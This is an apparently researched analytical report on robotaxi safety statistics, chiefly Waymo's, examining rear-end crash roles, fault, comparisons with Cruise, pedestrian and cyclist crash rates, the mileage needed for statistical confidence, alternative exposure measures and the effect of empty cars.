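A car's software has much more control over whether the car hits the vehicle ahead than over whether it is hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues calculated separate rates for the striking and struck roles in two-vehicle rear-end crashes. Each of these crashes has one vehicle in each role, so human drivers have the same rate for both, 0.43 per million miles.

| Role in a two-vehicle rear-end crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
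|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Struck from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |

Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only two crashes, but even the upper end of the interval is far below the human rate. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often, but that interval includes the possibility of no difference.

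The human benchmark counts both cars in a rear-end crash. So a fleet that never hit anyone from behind, but was hit as often as human drivers are, would show a reduction of about 50%, close to the hub's 48%.

The hub does not separate rear-end crashes in which Waymo's cars struck another vehicle from those in which they were struck, so the split can only be estimated roughly. If Waymo's cars were the striking vehicle in 2 of every 15 rear-end crashes, as in the IIHS data, then they were struck in about 76 of the 88 injury crashes. If human-driven cars were struck in half of the 169 expected crashes, or about 85, the reduction would be only 10%, which is well within chance. The estimate also depends on the hub's correction for injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without it, the expected number falls to about 57, and Waymo's cars would be struck a third more often than human-driven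 ones. Airbag crashes need no such correction, and the same calculation for them gives about 29 crashes in which Waymo's cars were struck, the same as the expected number.

These estimates ignore pile-ups and rely on a split taken from 15 crashes, so they cannot show whether the true rate is somewhat above or below the human rate. But they suggest that most of the reduction in rear-end crashes comes from Waymo's cars hitting fewer vehicles from behind.

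When a human driver is in a crash where any airbag deploys, one deploys in the driver's own car about two times in three (1.06 of 1.61 crashes per million miles). For Waymo, one deploys in its own car about one time in six (0.05 of 0.29). Front airbags respond to frontal impacts, so this difference is consistent with other vehicles mostly running into Waymo's cars.

Jang finds a similar pattern across all companies. In rear-end crashes above a set severity, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck (95% interval 5 to 23), whereas human drivers strike as often as they are struck. Without Waymo, the figure was 14 per 100, but the interval runs from 0 to 45.

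Minor crashes are no longer useful for this comparison because the June 2025 reporting rule disproportionately includes those in which the automated car did the striking. No human crash data have the same skew, so Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its total of minor crashes with that of human drivers. The rule change does not affect counts of crashes with injuries or airbag deployments.

### Do sudden stops invite rear-end crashes?

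Robotaxis have a reputation for stopping when a human driver would keep going. If they brake abruptly or for no visible reason, they may cause some of the crashes in which they are hit from behind. These crashes may instead happen because the driver behind is following too closely or looking at a phone, which a robotaxi can do little about.

The same pattern appears in older data, and it fits both explanations. Jang cites an analysis of California reports from 2014 to 2017 in which most automated-vehicle crashes were rear-end collisions with the automated vehicle in front, usually stopped or nearly stopped.

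Individual reports are also hard to interpret. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a federal record from June 2026, describes a Waymo in San Francisco waiting in a queue at a red light. When the queue cleared, the Waymo moved forward briefly, then stopped again for the light, and the car behind hit it. The stop was correct, but the driver behind may well have expected the Waymo to continue. In another San Francisco report from that month, also copied by Platform Aeronaut, a car hit a Waymo from behind while it was stopped at a red light. It is hard to see what the Waymo could have done differently. A passenger alleged minor injuries.

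Jang tested for abrupt braking by checking whether the automated cars were stationary at impact. They were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars, and Jang concludes that the data show no sign of such braking. This test is weak because a car that brakes hard may still be moving when the one behind reaches it, so abrupt braking could also produce a lower share of stationary cars.

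The best direct evidence comes from Teoh and colleagues, who read the crash narratives and judged whether the automated vehicle was the main contributor to each crash. In 53 police-reportable rear-end crashes, across all companies and including supervised testing, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 3 and the definite or possible main contributor in 7. So in at least 4 crashes, they judged that it might have been mainly responsible even though it was not the striking vehicle. This suggests that automated vehicles are sometimes mainly responsible for being hit from behind, but only in a minority of rear-end crashes.

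However, the companies write these narratives, and their wording can influence readers. Jang used a language model to determine from the narratives which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes where the recorded contact points showed that the automated vehicle struck the other, the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7. Human readers may do better, but they rely on the same narratives.

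Waymo responds that its crash rates already include any collision in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo. This is true, so sudden stops cannot be causing enough of these crashes to cancel the overall reduction. But the rates leave out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. If a Waymo stops suddenly, the next car stops in time and a third car hits that one, the crash counts against the two human drivers, not Waymo. The same gap exists for human drivers who brake suddenly, so it would favour Waymo only if its cars caused such crashes more often than people do. The published rates cannot show whether they do.

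### Why the rates leave out fault

Waymo counts every crash involving its automated cars, whether or not they caused it, on the grounds that fault is a legal determination. Excluding the crashes they didn't cause would also make the cars look safer than they are, because the human benchmark includes every crashed vehicle regardless of blame.

Counting crashes regardless of fault also matters for the dispute about sudden stops. People usually blame the driver behind for a rear-end crash, so a rate that counted only crashes where the automated vehicle was at fault would exclude most of those that an oddly timed stop might provoke.

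The drawback is that the rates mix the software's mistakes with events that no driver could have avoided. Liability insurance claims come closer to measuring fault because they depend on who has to pay. Waymo reports that a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million driverless miles, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. The injury reduction is larger than the hub's 82%, as expected if other drivers cause many of the remaining crashes. However, the two figures cover different periods, and not every injury leads to a claim.

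### Cruise had a different record

The pattern above is Waymo's, and there is little reason to expect it from another company's cars. The best available comparison is with Cruise, a General Motors robotaxi company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Cruise did not publish the mileage that Teoh and colleagues needed, so they could compare only each crash type's share of police-reportable crashes in driverless operation.

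| | Cruise (41 crashes) | Waymo (64 crashes) |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 17% | 30% |
| Side impact ("T-bone") | 29% | 17% |
| Backing | 12% | 2% |
| Automated car was definite or possible main contributor | 22% | 16% |
| On roads with a limit of 25 mph or less | 88% | 48% |

Cruise's most common crash type was the side impact, while Waymo's was the rear-end crash. With so few crashes, either difference could be chance. The gap in backing crashes (five against one) is harder to attribute to chance, but it is also the most extreme result among about a dozen types. Some of the contrast comes from where the cars drove, since 78% of Cruise's crashes were in San Francisco, compared with 39% of Waymo's. Cruise's crashes also tended to be more serious. Including crashes from supervised testing, Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes and 18% of Waymo's to be police-reportable.

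Crash rates from a single city give clearer evidence. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used the San Francisco mileage that Waymo and Cruise had reported to California's public utilities regulator. Waymo had about 14 crashes per million miles across roughly a million driverless miles. Cruise had about 59 in its pilot service and 64 in its later deployment, across three-quarters of a million miles in total. Waymo's rate was below the study's benchmark for human drivers, and Cruise's was well above it. These are early figures, and the reporting rules at the time included very minor contacts. Still, Cruise's rate was about four times Waymo's even though both companies ran Level 4 cars without drivers in the same city, so Waymo's rate would have been a poor predictor of Cruise's.

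## Are pedestrians and cyclists hit less often?

Per mile, Waymo's driverless cars are in far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers are. They also appear to be in fewer crashes that injure cyclists and motorcyclists, but that finding depends more on the choice of human benchmark. There is too little data to tell whether the same is true of other companies' cars.

The table shows injury crashes from Waymo's safety hub (271.3 million miles to June 2026) alongside police-reportable crashes of any severity from the IIHS study (50 million miles, 2021 to 2024).

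| Road user | Hub: expected | Hub: Waymo | Hub: rate ratio (95% interval) | IIHS: expected | IIHS: Waymo | IIHS: rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.16) | 4.2 | 1 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.26) | 2.5 | 3 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.37) | 2.5 | 1 | 0.40 (0.06 to 2.81) |
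| All crashes | 1,024 | 183 | 0.18 (0.15 to 0.21) | 203 | 64 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |

The hub intervals are calculated from its crash counts, with the expected numbers taken as exact. The IIHS expected numbers are the human crash rates multiplied by Waymo's mileage.

In the hub data, pedestrian injury crashes fell by 93%, compared with 82% for all injury crashes. In the invented fleet, by contrast, a low total hid a doubled pedestrian rate. Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 93% for pedestrians and 84% each for cyclists and motorcyclists up to March, and three more months of driving barely changed these figures. Without the hub's correction for injury crashes not reported to the police, the reductions to June would be about 89% for pedestrians, 80% for cyclists and 73% for motorcyclists.

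The IIHS figures look much less favourable. Waymo's cars had slightly more cyclist crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but the interval ranges from 62% fewer to almost four times as many.

### Why the cyclist figures differ

The small IIHS sample explains why its interval is so wide, but it doesn't fully explain the gap between its estimate and the hub's. If the hub's ratio of 0.14 also held for the crashes that IIHS counted, Waymo's cars would have had less than a 1% chance of three or more cyclist crashes in those 50 million miles. So the two sources are probably measuring different things.

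Better software since 2024 is an unlikely explanation, because *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* had already found significantly fewer cyclist injury crashes over nearly the same miles as the IIHS study.

The severity threshold matters more, because the IIHS count includes crashes without an injury. Across all companies, Teoh and colleagues found five cyclist crashes that might be police-reportable but were confident about only one, so at least two of Waymo's three were "maybe" cases. Excluding all "maybe" cases would leave Waymo with at most one cyclist crash and a ratio no higher than 0.40. The researchers also warn that Waymo's count is more likely to include extremely minor contacts, because federal rules require companies to report any involvement of a pedestrian or cyclist.

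The largest difference is in the human benchmark. The hub's 65 expected crashes equal 0.24 cyclist injury crashes per million miles, nearly five times the IIHS rate of 0.05. The hub's correction for unreported injuries accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from location, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive, while IIHS averages over whole urban areas. In the San Francisco region, Waymo's cars stayed roughly within the city in those years, but the IIHS benchmark also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas. At the hub's rate, human drivers would have had about 12 cyclist crashes over the IIHS mileage, and Waymo's three would give a ratio of 0.25.

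In the reverse calculation, the IIHS rates give 23 expected pedestrian crashes over 271.3 million miles, and 14 each for cyclists and motorcyclists. The hub's count of seven pedestrian crashes is still clearly low, with a ratio of 0.31 (0.12 to 0.63). The lower counts for cyclists, with a ratio of 0.66 (0.30 to 1.25), and motorcyclists, with a ratio of 0.58 (0.25 to 1.15), could be due to chance. This test is probably too harsh on Waymo, because the IIHS rates include suburbs with few cyclists and omit unreported crashes. But it favors Waymo in one respect, because it compares Waymo's injury crashes with human crashes of every severity.

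The reduction in pedestrian crashes therefore holds under either benchmark. Cyclist crashes are probably reduced too, but the estimated size of that reduction depends on how well Waymo's weighting reflects the amount of cycling on the streets its cars use.

### Who hit whom

Both data sets count crashes involving a pedestrian or cyclist, including those in which the person ran into the car. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counted these separately. It reported no collisions in which a Waymo struck a pedestrian or cyclist, and three in which a pedestrian or cyclist hit the side of a stopped Waymo at low speed. Two of the three happened only in simulation.

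Teoh and colleagues give the roles for 20 police-reportable crashes with people outside cars. These come from all companies and include supervised testing.

| Road user | Crashes | Automated vehicle was the striking vehicle | Automated vehicle was definite or possible main contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Scooter or similar device | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Motorcyclist | 5 | 0 | 0 |

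The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in only three of the 20. In the others, the pedestrian or rider ran into it, or the crash involved several vehicles.

The cyclist row is less reassuring, because the researchers judged that the automated vehicle was, or might have been, the main contributor in three of the five crashes, compared with 14% of police-reportable crashes of all types. A car can cause a crash without striking anyone, for instance by cutting across a cyclist who then hits its side. Five crashes are far too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to examine each cyclist crash as the mileage grows.

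In other crashes, another driver hits the cyclist or pedestrian. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report of a July 2026 crash in Miami Beach. A car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, and the impact threw the bicycle into the front of a stopped Waymo. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a Los Angeles driver who seriously injured a pedestrian that month, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo.

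The hub classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence, so crashes like these count as serious-injury crashes for Waymo. The benchmark counts human drivers' crashes the same way, which keeps the comparison fair. But it also means Waymo's cars may not have hit the pedestrian in all seven of its pedestrian crashes.

### How many miles are enough?

If human drivers would average λ crashes of some kind over a given distance, a fleet with the same risk has a probability of e^(−λ) of having none. A fleet with no crashes can show a lower rate at 95% confidence only if that probability is at most 5%, which requires λ to be at least 3.

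At the IIHS rate of 0.05 cyclist crashes per million miles, a fleet would need to drive 3 / 0.05 = 60 million miles without a cyclist crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Over Waymo's 50 million miles, a fleet matching human drivers would be expected to have 2.5 cyclist crashes and would have an 8% chance of having none. The IIHS study therefore could not have shown an improvement for cyclists at this confidence level, even if Waymo's cars had had no cyclist crashes.

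Each cyclist crash raises the number of miles needed. The fleet needs about 95 million miles with one crash and about 126 million with two. These figures come from a one-sided test, which checks only whether the fleet is better than human drivers. A two-sided test, which also checks whether it is worse, requires 74 million miles even with no crashes. A fleet whose true cyclist crash rate was half that of human drivers would need around 400 million miles to have a four-in-five chance of showing any reduction.

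Deaths are much rarer. According to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), 39,254 people died on US roads that year, in 3,294 billion miles of driving. Of these, 7,080 were pedestrians, or one for every 465 million miles. The table gives the same rate for each group and the number of deaths expected over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

| Event | Human rate per billion miles | Miles needed with none | Expected over Waymo's mileage |
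|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported cyclist crash (IIHS areas) | 50 | 60 million | 14 |
| Any road death (US) | 11.9 | 250 million | 3.2 |
| Pedestrian death (US) | 2.1 | 1.4 billion | 0.6 |
| Cyclist death (US) | 0.33 | 9 billion | 0.1 |
| Death of a pedestrian aged 14 or under (US) | 0.05 | 57 billion | 0.01 |

At the national rate, human drivers covering Waymo's entire mileage would more likely than not have killed no pedestrians. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June 2026, its fleet would take more than five years to reach the estimated requirement of 1.4 billion miles. The fleet is growing, which would shorten that time, and the true requirement is probably lower because Waymo drives in cities, where pedestrian deaths are concentrated. But no current fleet has driven enough miles to settle the question from deaths alone.

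In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this kind of calculation well known by estimating that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a lower overall death rate than human drivers. That distance seemed remote then, but Waymo's driverless cars had driven nearly that far by June 2026. Showing a lower rate of pedestrian deaths requires about five times that distance.

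### A small share of crashes, a large share of deaths

In the IIHS data, pedestrians and cyclists account for 3.3% of human drivers' police-reported crash involvements, but they made up 21% of road deaths nationally in 2024 (18% pedestrians and 3% cyclists). Motorcyclists, who are in a little over 1% of the crash involvements, made up another 16% of deaths.

The crash and death shares differ so much mainly because a person outside a car has so little protection. Nationally in 2024, about 10 pedestrians died for every 100 injured, compared with 1.2 for occupants of cars and light trucks. The two shares also come from different areas, and one counts vehicles while the other counts people, but those differences can't explain such a large gap.

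Early figures for 2025 suggest that traffic deaths fell but pedestrians made up about the same share of them. CCJ's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* gives NHTSA's first estimate of 36,640 traffic deaths, and GHSA (2026), an association of state highway safety offices, projects 6,732 pedestrian deaths.

A total crash rate counts every crash equally, so the crashes most likely to kill have very little effect on it. In the invented fleet whose pedestrian and cyclist crashes doubled, total crashes fell by 67.5%. Weighting the same changes by each crash type's share of national deaths gives an estimated reduction in deaths of only about 37%, assuming each type stayed as deadly as before.

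Counting only injury crashes helps, partly because pedestrians and cyclists make up 15% of the injury crashes expected on the streets Waymo uses. But an injury crash can involve anything from a bruise to a death. The hub's charts don't separate serious injuries by type of road user, so they don't show whether the remaining pedestrian crashes are more or less severe than those involving human drivers.

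### Darkness, children and car doors

In 2024, 76% of US pedestrian deaths happened in the dark, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026). Neither Waymo nor IIHS gives a pedestrian crash rate for night driving. The closest evidence covers all crash types combined. In that data, 41% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers.

These shares alone don't show that Waymo's cars are worse at night, since a taxi may do more of its driving then. Per mile driven at any hour, Waymo's cars had 52% fewer crashes in the dark than human drivers and 74% fewer in the light. If human drivers do a quarter of their miles in the dark and Waymo's cars do 38%, the reduction per mile driven in the dark would equal the reduction per mile driven in the light. Nobody has published the mileage by light condition needed to check this.

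Abdel-Aty and Ding, whose study Jang discusses, used data that mixed driverless and supervised cars. After matching for other conditions, they found that automated vehicles were 5.25 times as likely as human drivers to crash at dawn or dusk, but these periods account for only 4% of pedestrian deaths.

For children, even injuries are too rare to give a useful rate. NHTSA estimates that crashes injured 6,615 pedestrians aged 14 or under in 2024. At that rate, human drivers would injure about one child on foot per 500 million miles, or 0.5 children over all the miles Waymo has driven. The rate is surely higher on city streets near schools, but we could still learn little from a count of zero, one or two.

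Waymo and IIHS also lack a separate category for crashes in which a passenger opens a door into a cyclist's path. Taxi passengers often get out beside moving traffic, and these crashes can be severe. The hub leaves out crashes in which a Waymo was legally parked, so it may not count some door crashes at all.

### Companies other than Waymo

Of Cruise's 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, two involved pedestrians, one a cyclist and one a motorcyclist. That is 10% of its total, against 8% for Waymo (5 of 64). Because Cruise's total crash rate in San Francisco was several times Waymo's, these similar shares could still mean many more people hit per mile.

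In Jang's data for all companies, only two differences from human crashes held under every definition, and neither is specific to pedestrians or cyclists. The rates in this section do not apply to supervised driver assistance.

Data that California already collects could fill part of the gap. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* describes quarterly reports that robotaxi companies file with the state's public utilities regulator. The reports list collisions with pedestrians, with bicycles or scooters, and with motorcycles separately, and the companies also report their miles. That should allow per-mile comparisons between companies, although small fleets would have the same sample-size problem.

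### Uber, Cruise and a school in Santa Monica

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. It was a Level 4 prototype with a safety operator in the driver's seat. Human drivers kill one pedestrian in roughly half a billion miles, far more than Uber's test fleet had driven, so a single death was almost useless for estimating the fleet's long-run rate precisely. The investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal crash investigator, was far more informative. It found that Uber had not designed the software to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the operator had been looking at a phone. Both problems existed before the crash, when Uber's rate of pedestrian deaths was still zero.

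In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car then dragged her, which Teoh and colleagues think probably injured her further. In a crash rate, this counts as one pedestrian crash, just as it would if the car had stopped at once. Cruise also failed to report the crash fully to NHTSA, which led to a consent order in 2024. Crash rates for driverless cars depend on companies' own reports, so an incomplete report can make the rate inaccurate.

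In the most recent of the three cases, an empty Waymo hit a 9-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The child got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road between that car and the SUV ahead of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

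McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that the car was moving at less than 6 mph at impact. If that is right, braking removed most of the car's speed. Riggs, a University of San Francisco researcher quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, said the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed and that many human drivers exceed the limit in school zones.

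The car braked promptly, but 17 mph may still have been too fast beside a line of cars dropping off children. NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether the Waymo drove with appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, and what it did after the impact. A cautious human driver might have slowed down before any child appeared, while a careless one might have hit the girl at 25 mph. The hub would count one pedestrian injury crash in either case.

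Some dangerous driving never enters a crash rate because nobody gets hit. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo in Austin that drove past a school bus on January 12, 2026 while students were boarding. Waymo had already recalled its software over this behaviour in December 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened a query into that recall, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents came after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so the violations it covered did not add to the company's crash rate.

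## Is the mile the right unit of exposure?

Dividing crashes by miles counts every mile as equal exposure, even though a car may pass hundreds of pedestrians in a mile downtown and none in a mile on the freeway. A fleet can therefore lower its pedestrian crash rate just by driving where nobody walks. Crash risk also varies by hour. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reports Waymo research in which human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to five times higher than average on weekdays, and up to six times higher at weekends. Overnight driving is only about 1.5% of human mileage, so it barely affects the human average, but a taxi fleet may do a much larger share of its driving then.

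Exposure is the amount of opportunity to crash. Researchers mostly measure it in miles because public agencies already estimate how many miles people drive. Other units suit some questions better, but the matching data for human drivers is usually missing.

### Hours, trips, intersections and encounters

| Crashes per… | Question it suits | Data needed for both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | How much risk does a car add for each hour it is on the street? | Driving time, or average speed |
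| Trip | Is this ride safer than another way of making the same journey? | Completed trips, and all crashes, including those on the way to a pick-up |
| Passenger-mile | How much harm comes with moving people a given distance? | Miles, and the number of people on board |
| Intersection crossed | How well does the driver handle junctions? | Routes matched to a map |
| Encounter with a pedestrian or cyclist | How likely is the car to hit someone whose path it crosses? | Recordings from sensors or cameras, with one definition of an encounter |

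Crashes per hour equal crashes per mile multiplied by average speed. Two fleets that each have 2 crashes per million miles would have 30 per million hours at an average of 15 mph and 60 at 30 mph. An hourly rate therefore makes slow cars, including those stuck in traffic, look safer than a per-mile rate does.

Per-trip rates already exist for robotaxis in California. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, a third-party summary of Waymo's filings with the state's public utilities regulator, gives 7.1 collisions per 100,000 completed trips for the last quarter of 2025, an increase of 0.9. Worse driving could explain the increase, but so could longer trips. The rate has no good human comparison, since Waymo notes that no public source gives both crashes and mileage for taxis or human ride-hailing.

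Our World in Data (2025) calculates passenger-miles from the same California reports by multiplying the distance of each paid ride by the number of people on it. Three people sharing a five-mile ride travel 15 passenger-miles, and empty driving adds none. Passenger-miles are the natural unit for comparing a robotaxi with a bus, but a poor one for measuring risk to pedestrians, because adding passengers lowers the crash rate without making the car less likely to hit someone.

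Measuring crashes per intersection instead of per mile would probably make Waymo's safety record look better. Its cars have 96% fewer intersection injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and if its downtown routes cross more intersections per mile than the average driver's, the reduction per intersection is even larger.

### Two fleets, two rankings

An encounter could be any time a pedestrian or cyclist crosses the car's path within a few seconds of the car. In this invented example, Fleet A operates in suburbs and Fleet B downtown.

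| | Fleet A (suburbs) | Fleet B (downtown) |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 100 million | 100 million |
| Encounters with pedestrians per mile | 0.2 | 2 |
| Total encounters | 20 million | 200 million |
| Pedestrians hit | 10 | 40 |
| Hit per million miles | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Hit per million encounters | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Fleet B hits pedestrians four times as often as Fleet A per mile, but 60% less often per encounter. The per-mile rate is the right one for comparing how many pedestrians the fleets hit over the same distance. A city deciding which company's software to allow downtown is more interested in what happens when a pedestrian steps out, and Fleet B looks better on the per-encounter rate, which measures that.

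The per-encounter rate can also miss the safety gained by avoiding encounters. A car that takes a quieter street to avoid a crowd has fewer encounters and probably hits fewer people, but its rate per encounter may not improve.

### Measuring encounters and near-collisions

Researchers who use encounters as a denominator need a rule for identifying them. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026) counts a crossing when the pedestrian's track intersects the automated car's path, or when the pedestrian finishes moving across the road ahead of it. That rule excludes encounters in which a pedestrian gives up and stays on the kerb because the car does not slow down.

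Near-collisions could be counted instead of crashes, because they are much more common. Researchers often define them by time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would meet if both kept their speed and direction. *PRISA* (2026) uses roadside lidar, a laser sensor, to count these near-collisions, or conflicts, at intersections, with a limit of 1.5 seconds. Some of the conflicts it counts can be false. A cyclist riding alongside a pedestrian can register as one, and so can a turning car, because the software first predicts that it will go straight on. Counts also depend on the design of the intersection as well as on how people drive. One site had few conflicts between vehicles and people outside them because the traffic lights gave pedestrians a phase to themselves.

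Recordings from automated vehicles show roughly how much exposure varies. *PRISM* (2026) searched several public collections of driving scenes for near-misses. Scenes in Waymo's collection had an average of 5.9 pedestrians, compared with 28.6 in another collection, nuScenes. The software flagged near-misses in 11 of 286 Waymo scenes (3.8%) and in only one nuScenes scene. Research collections like these are not a random sample of a fleet's driving, so the 3.8% does not measure how often Waymo's cars nearly hit someone.

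*Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) compared automated vehicles with human drivers and found that the automated vehicles kept a longer time to collision near pedestrians and cyclists. It also found 15 cases of an automated vehicle inside a crosswalk zone while someone was crossing. Human-driven cars did this more often, but there are many more of them on the street, so comparing raw counts means little. Pedestrians slowed down near the automated vehicles even when the vehicles moved smoothly, possibly because they couldn't tell whether the car would yield. If so, some of the extra safety margin came from the pedestrians.

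*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) started from recordings of 411 interactions between pedestrians and automated vehicles and 2,404 between pedestrians and human-driven vehicles. The recordings contained too few near-misses for a safety analysis, so the researchers trained models of pedestrians and generated 29,934 dangerous sequences for each kind of vehicle. Any difference between the two sets of sequences depends on how realistic the simulated pedestrians are.

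Encounters between cyclists and vehicles can be measured from the bicycle. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) recorded 315 vehicles overtaking a bicycle in ordinary city traffic and measured the gap for 96 of them. The gap was under five feet, a common legal minimum, for 32 of those 96, or a third. But the sensor could only measure vehicles that passed within its range. If the other 219 all passed farther away, the share of close passes was about 10%, so even when counting encounters, the choice of denominator changes the result threefold. The same equipment could record how robotaxis pass cyclists.

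Test programmes produce per-encounter rates directly, because the testers choose the encounters. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the open-source driving software Autoware faced a person crossing away from a crosswalk in 33 situations, three times each. It hit the person in 78 of the 99 runs. In another 15, the car passed the crossing point first, and it avoided a collision by yielding in only six. Autoware did very poorly in this test, but the result cannot be compared with a rate from street driving, where most encounters are easy. It also does not apply to Waymo's cars, which run different software.

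None of these studies compares how often a deployed driverless fleet and human drivers on the same streets hit or nearly hit people per encounter. The companies' sensors must already record most of the encounters needed to calculate the fleet's rate.

### Twice the traffic, less than twice the crashes

Comparing simple crash rates between places can mislead, even with a perfect count of miles or encounters, because crashes do not rise in proportion to traffic. The traffic engineer Ezra Hauer explained this problem in a 1995 paper, *On exposure and accident rate*. If a road's traffic doubles and its crashes rise by only 40%, its crash rate per mile falls by 30%, even though nobody has improved the road or the driving.

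The same is true of people on foot and on bicycles, an effect that researchers call "safety in numbers". Rune Elvik and Torkel Bjørnskau pooled the available studies in 2017. Their estimates for crashes between motor vehicles and pedestrians can be written roughly as

crashes = k × V^0.50 × P^0.51

where V is the volume of motor traffic, P is the number of pedestrians and k depends on the place. An exponent of 1 would mean that crashes rise in proportion. With 0.51, doubling the number of pedestrians raises crashes by about 42%, so each pedestrian's risk falls by about 29%. The exponent for cyclists was 0.43, which makes the effect slightly stronger.

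As traffic grows, encounters between cars and pedestrians increase faster than crashes. If motor traffic and pedestrian numbers both double, cars and pedestrians cross paths about four times as often, but crashes only double. Crashes per encounter therefore fall by about half, even if nobody drives differently.

Suppose the two invented fleets drive on streets with equal motor traffic, but Fleet B's streets have ten times as many pedestrians. By the formula, a fleet that drove as well as Fleet A would hit about 3.2 times as many people on Fleet B's streets, or 32. Fleet B hit 40, about a quarter more. So Fleet B is much worse than Fleet A per mile, much better per encounter, and slightly worse once the calculation allows for safety in numbers.

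The formula describes an average over places, and the causes of the pattern are uncertain. Drivers may watch more carefully where they expect people, traffic may be slower on busy streets, or people may choose to walk where it is already safe. The cause matters for robotaxis. Slow traffic and good crossings should help any car, but software that monitors an empty street as closely as a crowded one would not benefit from added attention on busy streets. Its crashes might then rise more nearly in proportion to the number of pedestrians, and its advantage over human drivers would be smaller on the busiest streets.

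If a fleet and its human benchmark use the same streets at the same times, V and P are the same for both, and the curve distorts the comparison only slightly. It is a bigger problem when comparing two companies in different cities, or one company before and after it expands.

### Empty cars

Waymo's cars were empty in 48% of their police-reportable driverless crashes, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 81% of the crashes with an empty car caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with someone on board.

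Empty cars lower the injury rate even if the driving is no better. If their crashes had injured people as often as the occupied cars' crashes did, about 29 of the 64 crashes would have involved a known or possible injury, instead of 21. Raising the injury count on Waymo's safety hub by the same proportion would change its headline figure from 82% fewer injury crashes to about 75% fewer. This correction is rough because it relies on small numbers. But crashes with an airbag deployment, which do not depend on anyone being in the Waymo, are also down by 82%, so empty seats probably explain only a small part of the overall reduction.

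Empty cars explain more of the difference in how serious the crashes are. In the data that Jang analysed, 28% of driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Counting only occupied robotaxis raises the driverless share to 44% and narrows the gap to 21.8 points, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of the original gap. Because the data include only 80 occupied and 87 empty cars, that figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 20% to 65%. Jang also warns that cars on paid trips may use different roads, and drive at different times and speeds, from cars heading to their next pick-up.

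Neither Waymo nor any public agency publishes the mileage data needed to calculate separate crash rates for empty and occupied cars across the whole fleet. The closest available data are Waymo's quarterly reports to California's regulator, which divide miles by stage of the trip. Abdelhalim (2026) used these reports in *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles* and found that Waymo's cars had a passenger for 36% of their miles in the first month of commercial service and 55–57% since mid-2025. The cars were therefore empty for 43–45% of recent miles, which is close to the 48% of crashes in which the car was empty, so there is no sign that empty cars crash unusually often.

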